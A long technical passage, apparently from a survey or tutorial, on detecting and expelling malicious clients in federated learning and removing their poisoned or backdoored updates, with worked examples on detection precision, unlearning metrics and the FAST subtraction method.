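The mathematical guarantee relies on assumptions that rule out this problem. It holds for any number of malicious clients, but only if all honest clients' data and the server's data come from the same distribution and each client takes a single training step per round. It also requires the error function to have a simple shape, which the error functions of neural networks generally lack.

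FLTrust does not expel clients, because it calculates the scores from scratch each round. To use them for expulsion, an operator has to record them and decide how many low scores justify expelling a client.

### Comparing clients with their own past

An honest client with unusual data should be unusual in much the same way every time. FLDetector uses this idea. As *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* describes it, the server predicts each client's model from past models and flags the client if the prediction is far off over several rounds. The prediction uses an approximation of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how gradients change as the model changes. If $\hat\Delta_k(t)$ is the predicted update, a simple measure of suspicion over $N$ rounds is

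$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\lVert\Delta_k(t)-\hat\Delta_k(t)\rVert.$$

Suppose most clients return about 1 for some parameter, and one honest client with rare data returns about 5. A detector that looks for outliers would flag the honest client. But if the server predicts 4.9 for that client and receives 5.0, the difference is only 0.1. An attacker that returned +1 in the last round and returns −1 now is closer to most clients than the honest client is, but far from the value the server predicted for it.

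This should make FLDetector less sensitive to non-IID data, but *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that it could not identify malicious clients accurately in many cases, and attributes this to non-IID data. Romandini and colleagues add that FLDetector needs a lot of computation.

A client that trains normally on the same falsely labelled images in every round may be as predictable as an honest one, so a detector that looks for inconsistent updates could miss it. PoisonedFL, an attack that keeps the same direction throughout training, would presumably also be harder for such a detector to catch than an attack that keeps changing direction.

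The server also needs a history for each client, which rules out phones without identifiers. If it picks 100 of 10,000 vehicles at random per round, each vehicle takes part about once in 100 rounds, and the model may have changed greatly in between.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* proposes looking for malicious clients after the finished model has misclassified an input that an attacker targeted. Its method, FLForensics, uses checkpoints saved during training to find the clients responsible. Its detection accuracy was 1 or nearly 1 in all experiments, and on CIFAR-10 it flagged no honest clients. A simpler version that used only the misclassified input flagged more than 10% of them, or at least eight clients. Waiting gives the operator better evidence, but the search can't start until someone notices the misclassified input and recognises it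 as an attack, when the model is already in use.

### Making each model unlearn

A backdoored model's update can look statistically much like an honest one. In *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) try to tell the two apart by having the server make the model unlearn its ordinary task. They found that a backdoored model's loss then becomes unusually large, and that the parameters responsible for a backdoor are inactive on the ordinary task.

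In the MASA method, the server reconstructs each client's model by adding the client's update to the global model. It then trains each reconstructed model in reverse on a small clean dataset it holds, so that every step increases the loss. The server adds up the losses over all the steps and leaves clients with an abnormal total out of the round's average.

The total includes the loss after every step of unlearning. If three steps bring an honest model's loss to 0.5, 1 and 2, its total is 3.5. A backdoored model might also start at 0.5 but then reach 2 and 6, for a total of 8.5. Testing the original models on clean data could have failed to reveal this difference.

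Honest models trained on different data also unlearn differently, so Xu and colleagues combine each model with knowledge from the other clients' data before the reverse training. This makes the honest models more alike. It may also dilute a backdoor, so the server has to mix in enough to help unusual honest clients without hiding the attackers. The team tested MASA against six attacks and reports that it was effective on both IID and non-IID data.

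MASA requires the server to run a separate unlearning process for every participant in every round, which takes much more computation than calculating a median. It also relies on a property of backdoors, so there is less reason to expect it to catch an untargeted attack that damages the ordinary task directly. The server runs the unlearning on copies of the clients' models only to detect attackers, and this removes nothing from the global model.

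Many other detectors group the updates or look for unusual patterns in them. LFighter, for example, clusters the gradients of the model's output layer. DnC simplifies the updates before looking for outliers, but it has to know the number of attackers in advance. Romandini and colleagues conclude that existing detection techniques become ineffective if most clients are malicious, because these techniques need an honest majority for comparison.

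### When most clients are malicious

When most clients are malicious, the server needs evidence from outside the updates. *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) uses a small trial dataset on the server to test whether each client's update improves the model. FLTrust also keeps a small dataset on the server, but uses it to compute a reference direction to compare the updates with.

Let $\hat f(w)$ be the loss of model $w$ on the trial data, and let $w^{(k)}$ be the model that results from applying client $k$'s update alone. The improvement is

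$$\theta_k = \max\bigl(0,\ \hat f(w_t)-\hat f(w^{(k)})\bigr),$$

and the client's new trust weight is

$$\omega_k(t) = (1-\beta)\,\omega_k(t-1) + \beta\,\frac{\theta_k}{\sum_j\theta_j}.$$

The number $\beta$ determines how much the latest round counts. If no update improves the model, all clients receive equal shares for that round. The server then multiplies each update by its trust weight and adds the results, leaving out any update that does not reduce the trial loss.

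Suppose the trial loss is 1.00. Client A's update would reduce it to 0.94 and client B's to 0.98, while C's and D's would increase it. A's share of the improvement is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. If all four had a weight of 0.25 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the new weights are 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.125 each for C and D. C and D keep some trust even though they contribute nothing in this round. This protects honest clients, whose updates sometimes increase the loss by chance. Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge that it also lets attackers keep trust they earned earlier.

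They tested the method on heart recordings from five hospitals. The trial data were 100 recordings from a separate public collection, so the server did not need patient data from those hospitals. The table gives F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. An F1 score combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The undefended method is Adam, a common optimiser.

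| Attack | Malicious hospitals | No defence | FLTrust | Bant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | 0.811 | 0.800 | 0.830 |
| False labels | 3 of 5 | 0.041 | 0.753 | 0.777 |
| Random updates | 3 of 5 | 0.126 | 0.174 | 0.809 |
| Honest average times −0.5 | 4 of 5 | 0.036 | 0.125 | 0.676 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 2 of 5 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.770 |

Bant still worked when only one hospital was honest, although its score fell noticeably. FLTrust failed in three of the four attacks, including one where most hospitals were honest. By contrast, Cao and colleagues reported that FLTrust withstood an attack by 60% of clients with an error rate of 4%, but they tested it on handwritten digits with IID data and a server dataset drawn from the same source. Data differ more between real hospitals, and 100 outside recordings are a weaker guide to the correct update direction.

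FLTrust's formula does not require an honest majority, although Molodtsov and colleagues say that FLTrust relies on one. Its rescaling may have made the attack with the factor −0.5 more damaging, because that attack sends small updates and FLTrust enlarges small updates to full length. If the server's own direction is wrong in some round, four attackers could receive positive trust scores and have their updates enlarged.

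Bant needs only one honest client, but it also needs labelled trial data that resemble the honest clients' data. Its guarantee includes an error that grows with the differences between honest clients and does not disappear with more training. An honest client whose kind of data is missing from the trial set may look like an attacker, because its update may reduce the loss on its own data but increase the trial loss.

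The trial data may also fail to reveal a backdoor. A malicious client that trains on both ordinary and trigger images can improve the model on clean data and so earn trust. The main experiments tested Bant against false labels, reversed updates, random updates and two attacks that manipulate the average, but not against backdoors. The results therefore support using Bant when most clients are trying to ruin the model, but not when they are trying to plant a backdoor.

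### From suspicion to expulsion

A detector that seems accurate can still flag mostly honest clients. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, and the detector flags 95% of malicious clients and 5% of honest ones. On average, it flags 9.5 malicious clients and 49.5 honest ones. If the operator expels every flagged client, about 84% of those expelled are honest.

In general, if a share $q$ of clients is malicious, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $a$, the share of flagged clients that are really malicious is

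$$\frac{qd}{qd+(1-q)a}.$$

This share is called the precision. With the same detector, it is 93% if 40% of clients are malicious, 68% if 10% are, and 16% if 1% are. At 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for attackers who manipulate updates on phones, about one flagged client in 500 would be malicious. Detectors therefore look much better in experiments with many attackers than they would in a system with few.

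A false-alarm rate of 5% is not unusually high. Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 clients, 20 of which carried out a mixture of two attacks. On CIFAR-10 with moderate skew, it caught 99% of the attackers with a precision of 68%, so about nine of the roughly 29 clients it flagged were honest. That is about 5% of all the honest clients. On the digits, it caught about 14 attackers and wrongly flagged about six honest clients.

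The settings partly explain these errors. With 20 attackers, the settings allowed at most 180 clients to keep any weight, and the cap on each weight required at least 170 to keep some. FedLAW therefore had to exclude 20 to 30 clients regardless of the evidence. With the same settings and no attackers, it would still exclude at least 20 honest clients.

Evidence from more rounds can greatly improve the decision. In the example with 1,000 clients, the odds that a client is malicious are 1 to 99 before the server has any evidence. Each flag multiplies the odds by $0.95/0.05 = 19$, and each round without a flag divides them by 19. The probability that the client is malicious is 16% after one flag, 78% after two and almost 99% after three. This assumes that errors in different rounds are independent. The table compares several rules under the same assumption.

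| When the operator expels a client | Malicious clients expelled, of 10 | Honest clients expelled, of 990 | Honest share of those expelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in a single test | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| Flagged in both of two rounds | 9.0 | 2.5 | 22% |
| Flagged in at least three of five rounds | 10.0 | 1.1 | 10% |
| Flagged in at least four of five rounds | 9.8 | 0.03 | 0.3% |
| Flagged at least once in five rounds | 10.0 | 224 | 96% |

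In the last row, the operator tests every round but expels clients at the first flag. More testing then expels more honest clients, because each one has more chances to be flagged by mistake. Requiring four flags in five tests catches more attackers than a single test and expels almost no honest clients.

Non-IID data breaks the assumption of independence between rounds, because a client with rare data may look suspicious in every round. Suppose 20 of the 990 honest clients are so unusual that the detector flags them 95% of the time. If it flags the other 970 about 3% of the time, the overall false-alarm rate is still about 5%. The rule of four flags in five rounds now expels, on average, 9.8 attackers and about 19.5 honest clients, so two thirds of those expelled are honest. Another five rounds would not help, because the detector would keep flagging the same unusual clients.

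To distinguish honest clients with rare data from attackers, the operator needs evidence beyond how unusual their updates are. It could add examples of the rare data to the server's test set, compare a client's updates with its earlier ones, or check the client's device. If the clients are hospitals, the operator can ask them about their data. Two detectors that both look for outliers would probably accuse the same honest clients, so their agreement is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems.

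The operator can also respond to suspicion by leaving a client's update out of one round instead of expelling the client. This does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, and the client can take part again in the next round. The server can therefore leave out an update after a single flag and reserve expulsion for clients with a long record of suspicious updates. Such a record requires lasting identities and some form of score, which is why FedTrident, a system that combines detection with repair, keeps a rating for every client. Old evidence should gradually count for less, or an attacker could behave well for months and then send malicious updates while its rating is still good.

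Gathering evidence takes time, especially when clients take part rarely. In the fleet of 10,000 vehicles with 100 per round, a given vehicle takes about 500 rounds on average to appear five times. A short training job on phones lasts about that long. Any malicious update the server accepts in the meantime becomes part of the model.

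## Why expulsion is not enough and how removal is measured

Expelling a client stops its future updates, but its earlier ones stay in the model. *FedTrident* (2026), which describes a defence for a road-condition classifier, therefore treats removing past updates as a separate step after expulsion.

The attack also affects the later updates of honest clients. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this effect "knowledge permeation".

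Further training may overwrite an expelled client's influence, a process that researchers call natural forgetting. How well it works should depend on the attack. If an attacker has taught the model to confuse cats with dogs, every honest client with pictures of cats computes a higher loss, and its updates help correct the error. A backdoor causes no errors on pictures without the trigger, so honest clients' updates don't directly correct it, and it fades only if the parameters behind it change for other reasons.

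### How quickly a client's influence fades

The survey *Federated Unlearning* reports an experiment that compared image classifiers after 100 rounds of training with and without one honest client. With bird photos divided evenly among 29 clients, accuracy on the client's own training photos was 99.5% when it took part and 68% when it did not. Accuracy on new photos, which is what a standard test measures, hardly changed (70.7% with the client, 69.4% without), so such a test would have missed almost all of the client's influence.

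The second experiment tested natural forgetting with 50,000 small photos in 100 classes, divided among 500 clients. The server picked 20 clients per round, and one client left after round 50. With random selection, a client takes part about twice in 50 rounds. In the remaining rounds on IID data, the model still gave more definite and more accurate answers on the departed client's photos than a model trained without that client. On non-IID data, the difference disappeared after a few rounds.

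Romandini and colleagues' explanation is that clients with similar data send updates that keep reinforcing what the model has already learned, while more varied updates change more of the parameters and overwrite old influences sooner.

The work on FedUP, a pruning method, tested whether a model naturally forgets a backdoor after the attackers are expelled. Between 30% and just under half of the clients planted a backdoor in a classifier for small photos. Before expulsion, the model gave the attackers' answer on 73 to 93% of the malicious data, depending on the setting, compared with 1 to 4% for models retrained without the attackers. The team then expelled the attackers and trained for ten more rounds without any other repair. The backdoor weakened at first but did not disappear, although it faded more on non-IID data. Full retraining took 23 to 56 rounds in these settings, so the test does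 not show whether natural forgetting would have removed the backdoor in the same number of rounds.

Ordinary training is better at restoring lost accuracy than at removing a backdoor. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* describes FAUN, a repair method that first counteracts the attackers' recent updates and then continues training with the honest clients. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the further training. After an untargeted attack, an operator may therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by expelling the attackers and continuing to train, but this is not a reliable way to remove a backdoor.

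### The retrained model as the standard

The usual aim of removal is a model that nobody can tell apart from the retrained model, the one obtained by training again from the start without the removed clients. Training involves chance, for example in the initial parameters and the choice of clients, so retraining can produce many different models. The formal condition therefore compares probability distributions. Let $w^u$ be the repaired model, $w^r$ the retrained model and $g$ a function that reads some piece of information from a model. The survey *Federated Unlearning* calls the two indistinguishable if

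$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(g(w^u),\,g(w^r)\bigr)=0,$$

and approximately indistinguishable if the value is below a small threshold $\varepsilon$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

For example, $g$ might indicate whether a model classifies a certain car photo containing a trigger as a bird. Suppose 2% of retrained models and 10% of repaired models do so. The divergence is $0.1\ln(0.1/0.02)+0.9\ln(0.9/0.98)\approx 0.084$. It would be zero if the two shares were equal.

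Strict indistinguishability requires that an attacker cannot find any function $g$ that extracts information specific to the removed data. An experiment tests only a few functions, so it can show that removal has failed but cannot prove that it has succeeded.

Liu and colleagues use a condition that is easier to test. A repair provides "full consistency" if the repaired and retrained models give the same predictions on a chosen set of samples. However, a model with a working backdoor could pass if none of the samples contains the trigger. The condition is also too strict, because two retraining runs will usually disagree on a few samples. A better test is whether the repaired model differs from retrained models more than they differ from one another.

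A successfully repaired model may still perform well on the removed client's data. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, point out that the remaining clients often have similar data, from which a retrained model learns much of the same information. In the bird experiment, the model retrained without the client still classified 68% of the client's photos correctly. Pushing that figure to zero in the repaired model would have made it less like the retrained one. A retrained model can also match some of an attacker's false labels by mistake. In one of FedUP's tests on pictures of clothing, the retrained model's predictions matched 21% of the false labels, and the repaired model's matched 20%.

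An operator who only wants a safe model doesn't need the repaired model to be indistinguishable from a clean one. The repaired model must not follow the attacker's instructions more often than a clean model would, and it must do its ordinary task about as well. It may still show traces of the attacker's harmless data. Romandini and colleagues tested what happens when FedUP removes an honest client by mistake. In one setting, the model's accuracy on that client's data fell from 99% to 86%, still well above its 76% accuracy on test data. Such a trace could be a serious failure for someone who had asked for their data to be deleted, but it does no harm to security and lets the model keep useful knowledge.

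Matching the retrained model does not guarantee safety either. If ten clients planted a backdoor and the operator found only eight, the retrained model would still include the other two in its training. Even perfectly removing the eight clients' influence could therefore leave a working backdoor.

### Retraining and going back to a checkpoint

Full retraining meets the standard by definition and requires no record of individual updates, but the honest clients must take part again. The survey *Federated Unlearning* notes that some may have left or become unavailable, and that repeating the training takes time, computation and energy. The operator also cannot safely use the compromised model in the meantime. Retraining may be acceptable for a small model and twenty hospitals, but a job that ran on phones for ten days would need roughly ten more.

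The alternative is to restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of the global model) from before the attack and continue training with the remaining clients. If the attacker first took part in round $a$ and the operator discovers it after $T$ rounds, the server repeats $T-a$ rounds from $w_a$ instead of all $T$. If the server saves a checkpoint only every $c$ rounds, it repeats up to $c-1$ more. The checkpoint contains nothing from the attacker, so the resulting model is as free of the attacker's influence as one retrained from scratch.

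How much work a checkpoint saves depends almost entirely on when the attack began. Suppose a training run has lasted 500 rounds. If a malicious client joined in round 450 and attacked at once, the server repeats 50 rounds. If it joined in round 20, the server repeats 480, and the checkpoint saves only 4% of the work. Returning to the checkpoint also discards all the progress honest clients have contributed since then.

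When a large system selects clients at random, it may have almost no clean checkpoints. In the fleet of 10,000 vehicles with 1% attackers and 100 participants per round, the chance that the first five rounds contain no attacker is below 1%, so the operator would have to go back almost to the start.

A client may also have behaved honestly until it turned malicious, for instance when someone hijacked it. A checkpoint from just before that change is then safe, even though it contains the client's earlier honest updates. The change is hard to date, because the round in which a detector flagged the client is only the latest point at which it could have happened. A careful operator would therefore restore a checkpoint from further back.

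Checkpoints need little storage. A model with 1.66 million parameters takes up about 6.6 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so a copy from each of 500 rounds needs 3.3 gigabytes. Even a server that never stores individual updates can keep these checkpoints. But if the clients are anonymous, the server may be unable to identify which checkpoint is free of a malicious client's influence.

Going back to an earlier model is therefore best when the attack is recent and the operator can date it. Full retraining is better when the attackers were present from the start and the model takes little compute to train. Some methods compromise between the two. Crab, as Liu and colleagues describe it, restarts from a past model that the attackers had not yet affected much and uses selected records to speed up recovery.

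### What to measure after a repair

The attack success rate and the accuracy on clean data are the basic security metrics. An operator should compare both with the retrained model's values, not with a perfect score.

The tests of FAUN show why one measure of removal is not enough. Twenty clients, six of them malicious, trained a digit classifier for 200 rounds on IID data. The tests compared FAUN with full retraining and three methods that use stored history: FedRecover, which estimates what the honest clients would have sent, FedEraser, which corrects their old updates, and Crab. Separate experiments covered the backdoor and the untargeted attack. All figures except the times are percentages.

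| Method | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy after backdoor | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Membership test after untargeted attack | Time after untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 0.5 | 97.3 | 96.3 | 51.9 | 124 s |
| FedRecover | 0.5 | 90.4 | 92.7 | 58.2 | 790 s |
| FedEraser | 1.1 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 69.3 | 490 s |
| Crab | 0.8 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 57.9 | 376 s |
| Full retraining | 0.3 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 48.3 | 406 s |

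All five methods look equally good when judged by backdoor success alone, but their clean accuracy differs by up to seven points. FedRecover and FedEraser were also slower than the retraining they were supposed to replace, at least on this small task.

#### Distance to the retrained model

Researchers can measure the distance between two models' parameters or between their outputs. Distance in parameters is hard to interpret because two networks can behave identically with very different parameters, for example if two internal units have swapped places. A backdoor might also depend on a small change that barely affects the total distance. Some tests measure the repaired model's distance from the poisoned model, but a large distance shows only that the repair changed something.

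A simple comparison of behaviour is the symmetric absolute percentage error, which the survey *Federated Unlearning* includes in its list. For test accuracies $A_u$ and $A_r$ of the repaired and the retrained model, it is

$$\frac{|A_u-A_r|}{A_u+A_r}.$$

For FedRecover's accuracy of 92.7% and the retrained model's 97.8%, this gives 0.027. Two models with equal accuracy get a zero even if they make completely different mistakes, so comparing their answers sample by sample is more informative.

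#### Membership tests

A membership inference attack tests whether a model was trained on a particular example. It usually relies on models' tendency to be more confident about examples they trained on. If half of the test examples come from the training data, guessing gives a score of 50%, so FedEraser's 69.3% suggests that much of the removed clients' data still left a trace.

The attack's score on the retrained model is a better target than exactly 50%. *EASE* (2026) reports the absolute gap between the attack's scores on the repaired and retrained models, so a score that is too low also counts against the repair. It also uses a stricter test, which sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags only 1% of examples the model never saw. This test can reveal traces that an average score can miss. Suppose the attack recognises 5% of the removed examples with certainty and guesses on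 the rest. Its overall score may be only 51%, but at the strict threshold it flags about 6% of the removed examples, six times the rate expected by chance.

A score of 50% does not prove that the data have left no trace. *Split Federated Unlearning* (2026) says it shows that the attack does no better than chance, not that forgetting is certified. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) says that no set of such attacks can rule out remaining traces.

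Membership tests are hard to use against attackers because they require the expelled client's data, which a malicious client is unlikely to provide. The tests also address privacy more than safety. An attacker that sent random numbers had no training examples for the model to reveal, but its updates may still have damaged the model.

#### Time and communication

The usual measure of speed is the retraining time divided by the repair time. FAUN's ratio in the table is 406/124, or about 3.3, and FedRecover's is about 0.5. Counting rounds gives FAUN a higher ratio of 4, from 200 rounds to 50, but this ignores the extra server computation in its early rounds.

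Measurements of communication also depend on what researchers count. *Split Federated Unlearning*, which deals with networks divided between client and server, includes transferred models, intermediate results and gradients. It counts the steps carried out when removing a client but assumes a fixed 40 rounds when removing a class of data, which hides the advantage of a method that recovers in five. Liu and colleagues define efficiency only for repairs that already match the retrained model, which is sensible, since a fast repair is of little use if the backdoor still works.

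### When a low attack success rate means a broken model

A repair can stop a backdoor by destroying the model's ability to classify anything. In an invented example, a model sorts photos into ten classes, one of which is birds, and a trigger makes it call any object a bird. The operator tests the model on 1,000 clean photos, 100 from each class, and on 900 photos of objects other than birds that contain the trigger.

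One repair subtracts far too much, and the model now calls every photo a ship. Another switches off the answer "bird" altogether. The invented results, in per cent, are:

| Model | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on birds | Trigger photos classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 93 | 90 | 90 | 6 |
| Always answers "ship" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Never answers "bird" | 0 | 82 | 0 | 70 |
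| Good repair | 3 | 90 | 89 | 87 |
| Retrained | 2 | 91 | 90 | 89 |

The two broken models score better than the retrained one if attack success is the only measure. Comparing clean accuracy reveals the model that always answers "ship", which scores 10% against the retrained model's 91%. The model without birds is harder to detect this way because it loses only nine points, and it would lose only about one if there were 100 equally common classes. Comparing accuracy class by class makes its failure obvious.

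The last column is useful because the attack success rate falls whenever the model stops classifying triggered images as "bird", even if the new label is also wrong. A car with the trigger should be classified as a car again, but classifying it as a ship lowers the rate just as much.

An operator seldom has a retrained model for such a comparison, and one that did would simply use that model. An old checkpoint can provide a rough reference for clean accuracy in each class. The operator can also test the repair method on a smaller system by planting a known backdoor, then comparing a repaired copy with a retrained one. This can rule out a repair method that breaks models, but it does not show whether the unknown trigger in the real model has stopped working.

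### Tests on more realistic data

Researchers have tested most removal methods only on artificial differences between clients. *Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 earlier methods, all tested by dividing a single dataset among the clients. If the dataset contains images of digits, such a split can give one client more sevens and another more zeros, but all the images come from the same source. Real organisations may use different cameras or scanners, so their images of the same digit may look different.

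In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, clients performed the same task with data from different collections. Nine clients learned to recognise digits, using two collections of handwritten digits and one of photographed numbers. Two other tasks mixed small and large photos of everyday objects, one with 9 classes and the other with 65. One client asked for one class of its data to be forgotten, and only that client retrained. The benchmark compared deleting the data and retraining, giving the data false labels, and setting the most relevant parts of the network to zero. The table shows overall accuracy, then the requesting client's accuracy on the class to be forgotten, both in per cent.

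| Method | Digits | Photos, 9 classes | Photos, 65 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 94.1 / 99.0 | 90.9 / 94.3 | 69.5 / 62.9 |
| Delete and retrain | 95.7 / 97.9 | 88.5 / 82.8 | 73.0 / 45.7 |
| False labels | 95.6 / 96.5 | 88.6 / 83.7 | 69.9 / 51.4 |
| Set to zero | 87.2 / 0.0 | 73.7 / 7.9 | 60.3 / 0.0 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that existing removal methods have been reported as more effective than they are, because tests used artificial data and assumed that all clients would help with retraining. Their best evidence is the harm to other clients. Setting parts of the network to zero made the digit model fail to recognize the digit 0 in every client's data, although eight of the nine clients had not requested any removal. In the nine-class task, even deletion and retraining reduced one other client's accuracy on the target class from 100% to 74%.

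The evidence that the gentler methods failed to make the model forget is weaker. The other eight clients still had zeros in their data, so a properly retrained model should recognise zeros too, and 97.9% may be close to the right result. The benchmark's version of retraining can't be used to check this, because the other clients kept a model that had already learned from the deleted data. Huang and colleagues also took their results on artificial splits from earlier studies instead of running the same procedure on both kinds of data. They changed both the data and the number of clients that retrain at once, so the two effects are hard to separate.

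The benchmark involved no attackers, and removing one class at one client is a different task from removing a malicious client. The damage to other clients is still relevant, because a repair that performs well on average may ruin the model for a hospital with unusual scanners. The server has no access to that hospital's data, but it can ask each remaining client to test the repaired model locally and report any large drop in performance before the model goes back into use.

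## FAST: subtracting a malicious client's past updates

Going back to a checkpoint discards everything honest clients have added since the attack began. FAST, which Guo and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the final model and tries to remove only what the malicious client contributed. The server does this using stored updates, without help from the attacker, who is unlikely to cooperate, or from the honest clients, some of whom may have left.

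Other methods also subtract stored updates. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024), lists several, including MetaFul, which subtracts an average of the client's past updates and then fine-tunes the model. In FAST, the server subtracts the updates and uses an accuracy test to decide when to stop.

### How FAST works

The survey *Federated Unlearning* describes the method, and Romandini and colleagues describe it again in their paper on FedUP. Together the two accounts give these steps:

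1. During training, the server stores every client's update from every round.
2. Once it knows that a client is malicious, it subtracts that client's contribution to one round from the final model.
3. It measures the accuracy of the new model and compares it with the accuracy before the subtraction.
4. If accuracy has risen, the server assumes that some of the attacker's influence is still there and subtracts the contribution to another round. It continues until accuracy stops rising or it reaches a maximum number of attempts.
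5. It trains the resulting model on a small benchmark dataset of its own, because the subtraction may also have damaged what the model learned from honest clients.

The FedUP paper is a better source for the stopping rule than the survey, which distinguishes two cases but gives the same condition, rising accuracy, for both.

In symbols, let $m$ be the malicious client and $t_1, t_2, \dots$ the rounds in which it took part, in the order in which the server works through them. The server starts with $u_0 = w_T$, the final model, and calculates

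$$u_j = u_{j-1} - p_m\,\Delta_m(t_j).$$

The procedure continues as long as $u_j$ is more accurate than $u_{j-1}$. Neither account specifies the order of the rounds or whether a single drop in accuracy ends the procedure. A simple version works backwards from the latest round, stops at the first drop and keeps the model from just before that drop.

FAST apparently requires the server to know already which clients are malicious. None of the descriptions includes a detection step, and the accuracy check only determines how much of a known malicious client's history to remove. Romandini and colleagues review detectors separately and place FAST among the methods that repair a model afterwards, while the summary by Jeong and colleagues covers only subtraction and fine-tuning. This arrangement is common. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also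 describes unlearning as happening after the server has identified the malicious clients.

Some other methods have similar names. Fast-FedUL (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) needs no further training and corrects for the skew that the removed client caused. FATS (Tao, Yu and colleagues) limits in advance how much the model can depend on any one client's data, and retrains only when a removal would have changed the random choices made during training. It doesn't subtract updates. Another method called FAST (Li, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) deals with clients that take part unpredictably, not with removal.

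### Subtraction with and without reweighting

If the server removes all of client $m$'s contributions, the result is

$$w_T - \sum_{t:\,m\in S_t} p_m\,\Delta_m(t).$$

This leaves the other clients' contributions at their old weights, which no longer add up to one. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Phase Federated Deep Unlearning via Weight-Aware Rollback and Reconstruction*, use a version that corrects this. For each round, they replace the average update with

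$$\frac{1}{1-p_m}\Bigl(\sum_{k\in S_t}p_k\,\Delta_k(t)-p_m\,\Delta_m(t)\Bigr),$$

which is the average that the server would have calculated from the same updates without client $m$.

The three clients with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 returned +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2 for some parameter, giving a weighted average of +0.14. If the third client, which has 600 examples, is malicious, plain subtraction removes its contribution of 0.12 and leaves +0.02. Dividing by 0.4, the total weight of the other two clients, gives their correct average of +0.05. With several malicious clients, the server subtracts all their contributions and divides by one minus their total weight. The accounts of FAST mention only the subtraction, not the division.

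Reweighting gives exactly the right result for the first round of an attack, because the honest clients started that round from a clean model. From the next round on, they start from a poisoned one. Write $U_k(w)$ for the update that client $k$ computes when it receives model $w$. Full subtraction with reweighting then gives

$$w_0+\sum_t\sum_{k\neq m}\frac{p_k}{1-p_m}\,U_k(w_t),$$

while retraining with the same honest clients in each round gives

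$$w_0+\sum_t\sum_{k\neq m}\frac{p_k}{1-p_m}\,U_k(w^r_t),$$

where $w^r_t$ is the retrained model at the start of round $t$. The weights now agree. But the honest updates in the server's records are responses to $w_t$, the poisoned model, and no amount of subtracting and dividing turns them into responses to $w^r_t$.

### A worked case

Suppose three clients with equal weights train a model with one parameter, which starts at 4. The best value for the two honest clients is 0, and each of them always sends an update of −0.5 times the current value, which would move the parameter halfway to 0. The attacker always sends +6, which adds 2 to the parameter after averaging. Retraining uses only the honest clients, so it halves the parameter in every round.

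| Round | Model at start | Update of each honest client | Honest clients' joint contribution | Attacker's contribution | Model at end | Retrained model at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | −2.00 | −1.33 | +2.00 | 4.67 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.67 | −2.33 | −1.56 | +2.00 | 5.11 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5.11 | −2.56 | −1.70 | +2.00 | 5.41 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5.41 | −2.70 | −1.80 | +2.00 | 5.60 | 0.25 |

The server now subtracts the attacker's contributions from 5.60, one at a time:

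| Contributions removed | Model | Distance from the honest optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −2.40 | 2.40 |

Subtracting everything the attacker sent overshoots, because the honest clients had been correcting for the attack. In round 4, each of them sent −2.70, whereas they would have sent only −0.25 in a retraining run. Those large corrections stay in the model after the server removes the attacker's updates.

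It is possible to work out how much of the attack is really left. The honest clients remove a third of the parameter's value in every round, so the attacker's +2 from round 1 has shrunk to 0.59 by the end of round 4. Its later contributions have shrunk to 0.89, 1.33 and 2.00. That makes 4.81 in total, although the attacker sent 8. Subtracting 4.81 would give 0.79, which is where the model would be if the attacker had sent zeros. (The retrained model is at 0.25 because it also gives the honest clients more weight.)

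Reweighting makes the result worse here because it multiplies the honest clients' corrections by 1.5. The model ends up at −5.59, about as far from the optimum as the poisoned model was.

The overshoot grows with the length of the attack. After 20 rounds, the parameter is almost exactly 6, but the attacker has contributed 40, so full subtraction gives −34.

FAST's accuracy check prevents this. If accuracy improves as the parameter gets closer to 0, accuracy rises with each of the first three subtractions and falls with the fourth, so the server keeps the value after the third, −0.40. After 20 rounds, theserver would again stop at three subtractions, which would leave the parameter very close to 0. FAST therefore needs the stopping rule, at least against an attack that honest clients resist.

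However, four more rounds of ordinary training would do as well in this example as FAST's −0.40, without any stored updates. If the server expelled the attacker and let the honest clients continue, the parameter would fall from 5.60 to 2.80, 1.40, 0.70 and 0.35. FAST saves those rounds, which matters if the honest clients are no longer available or each round takes a lot of time or computation.

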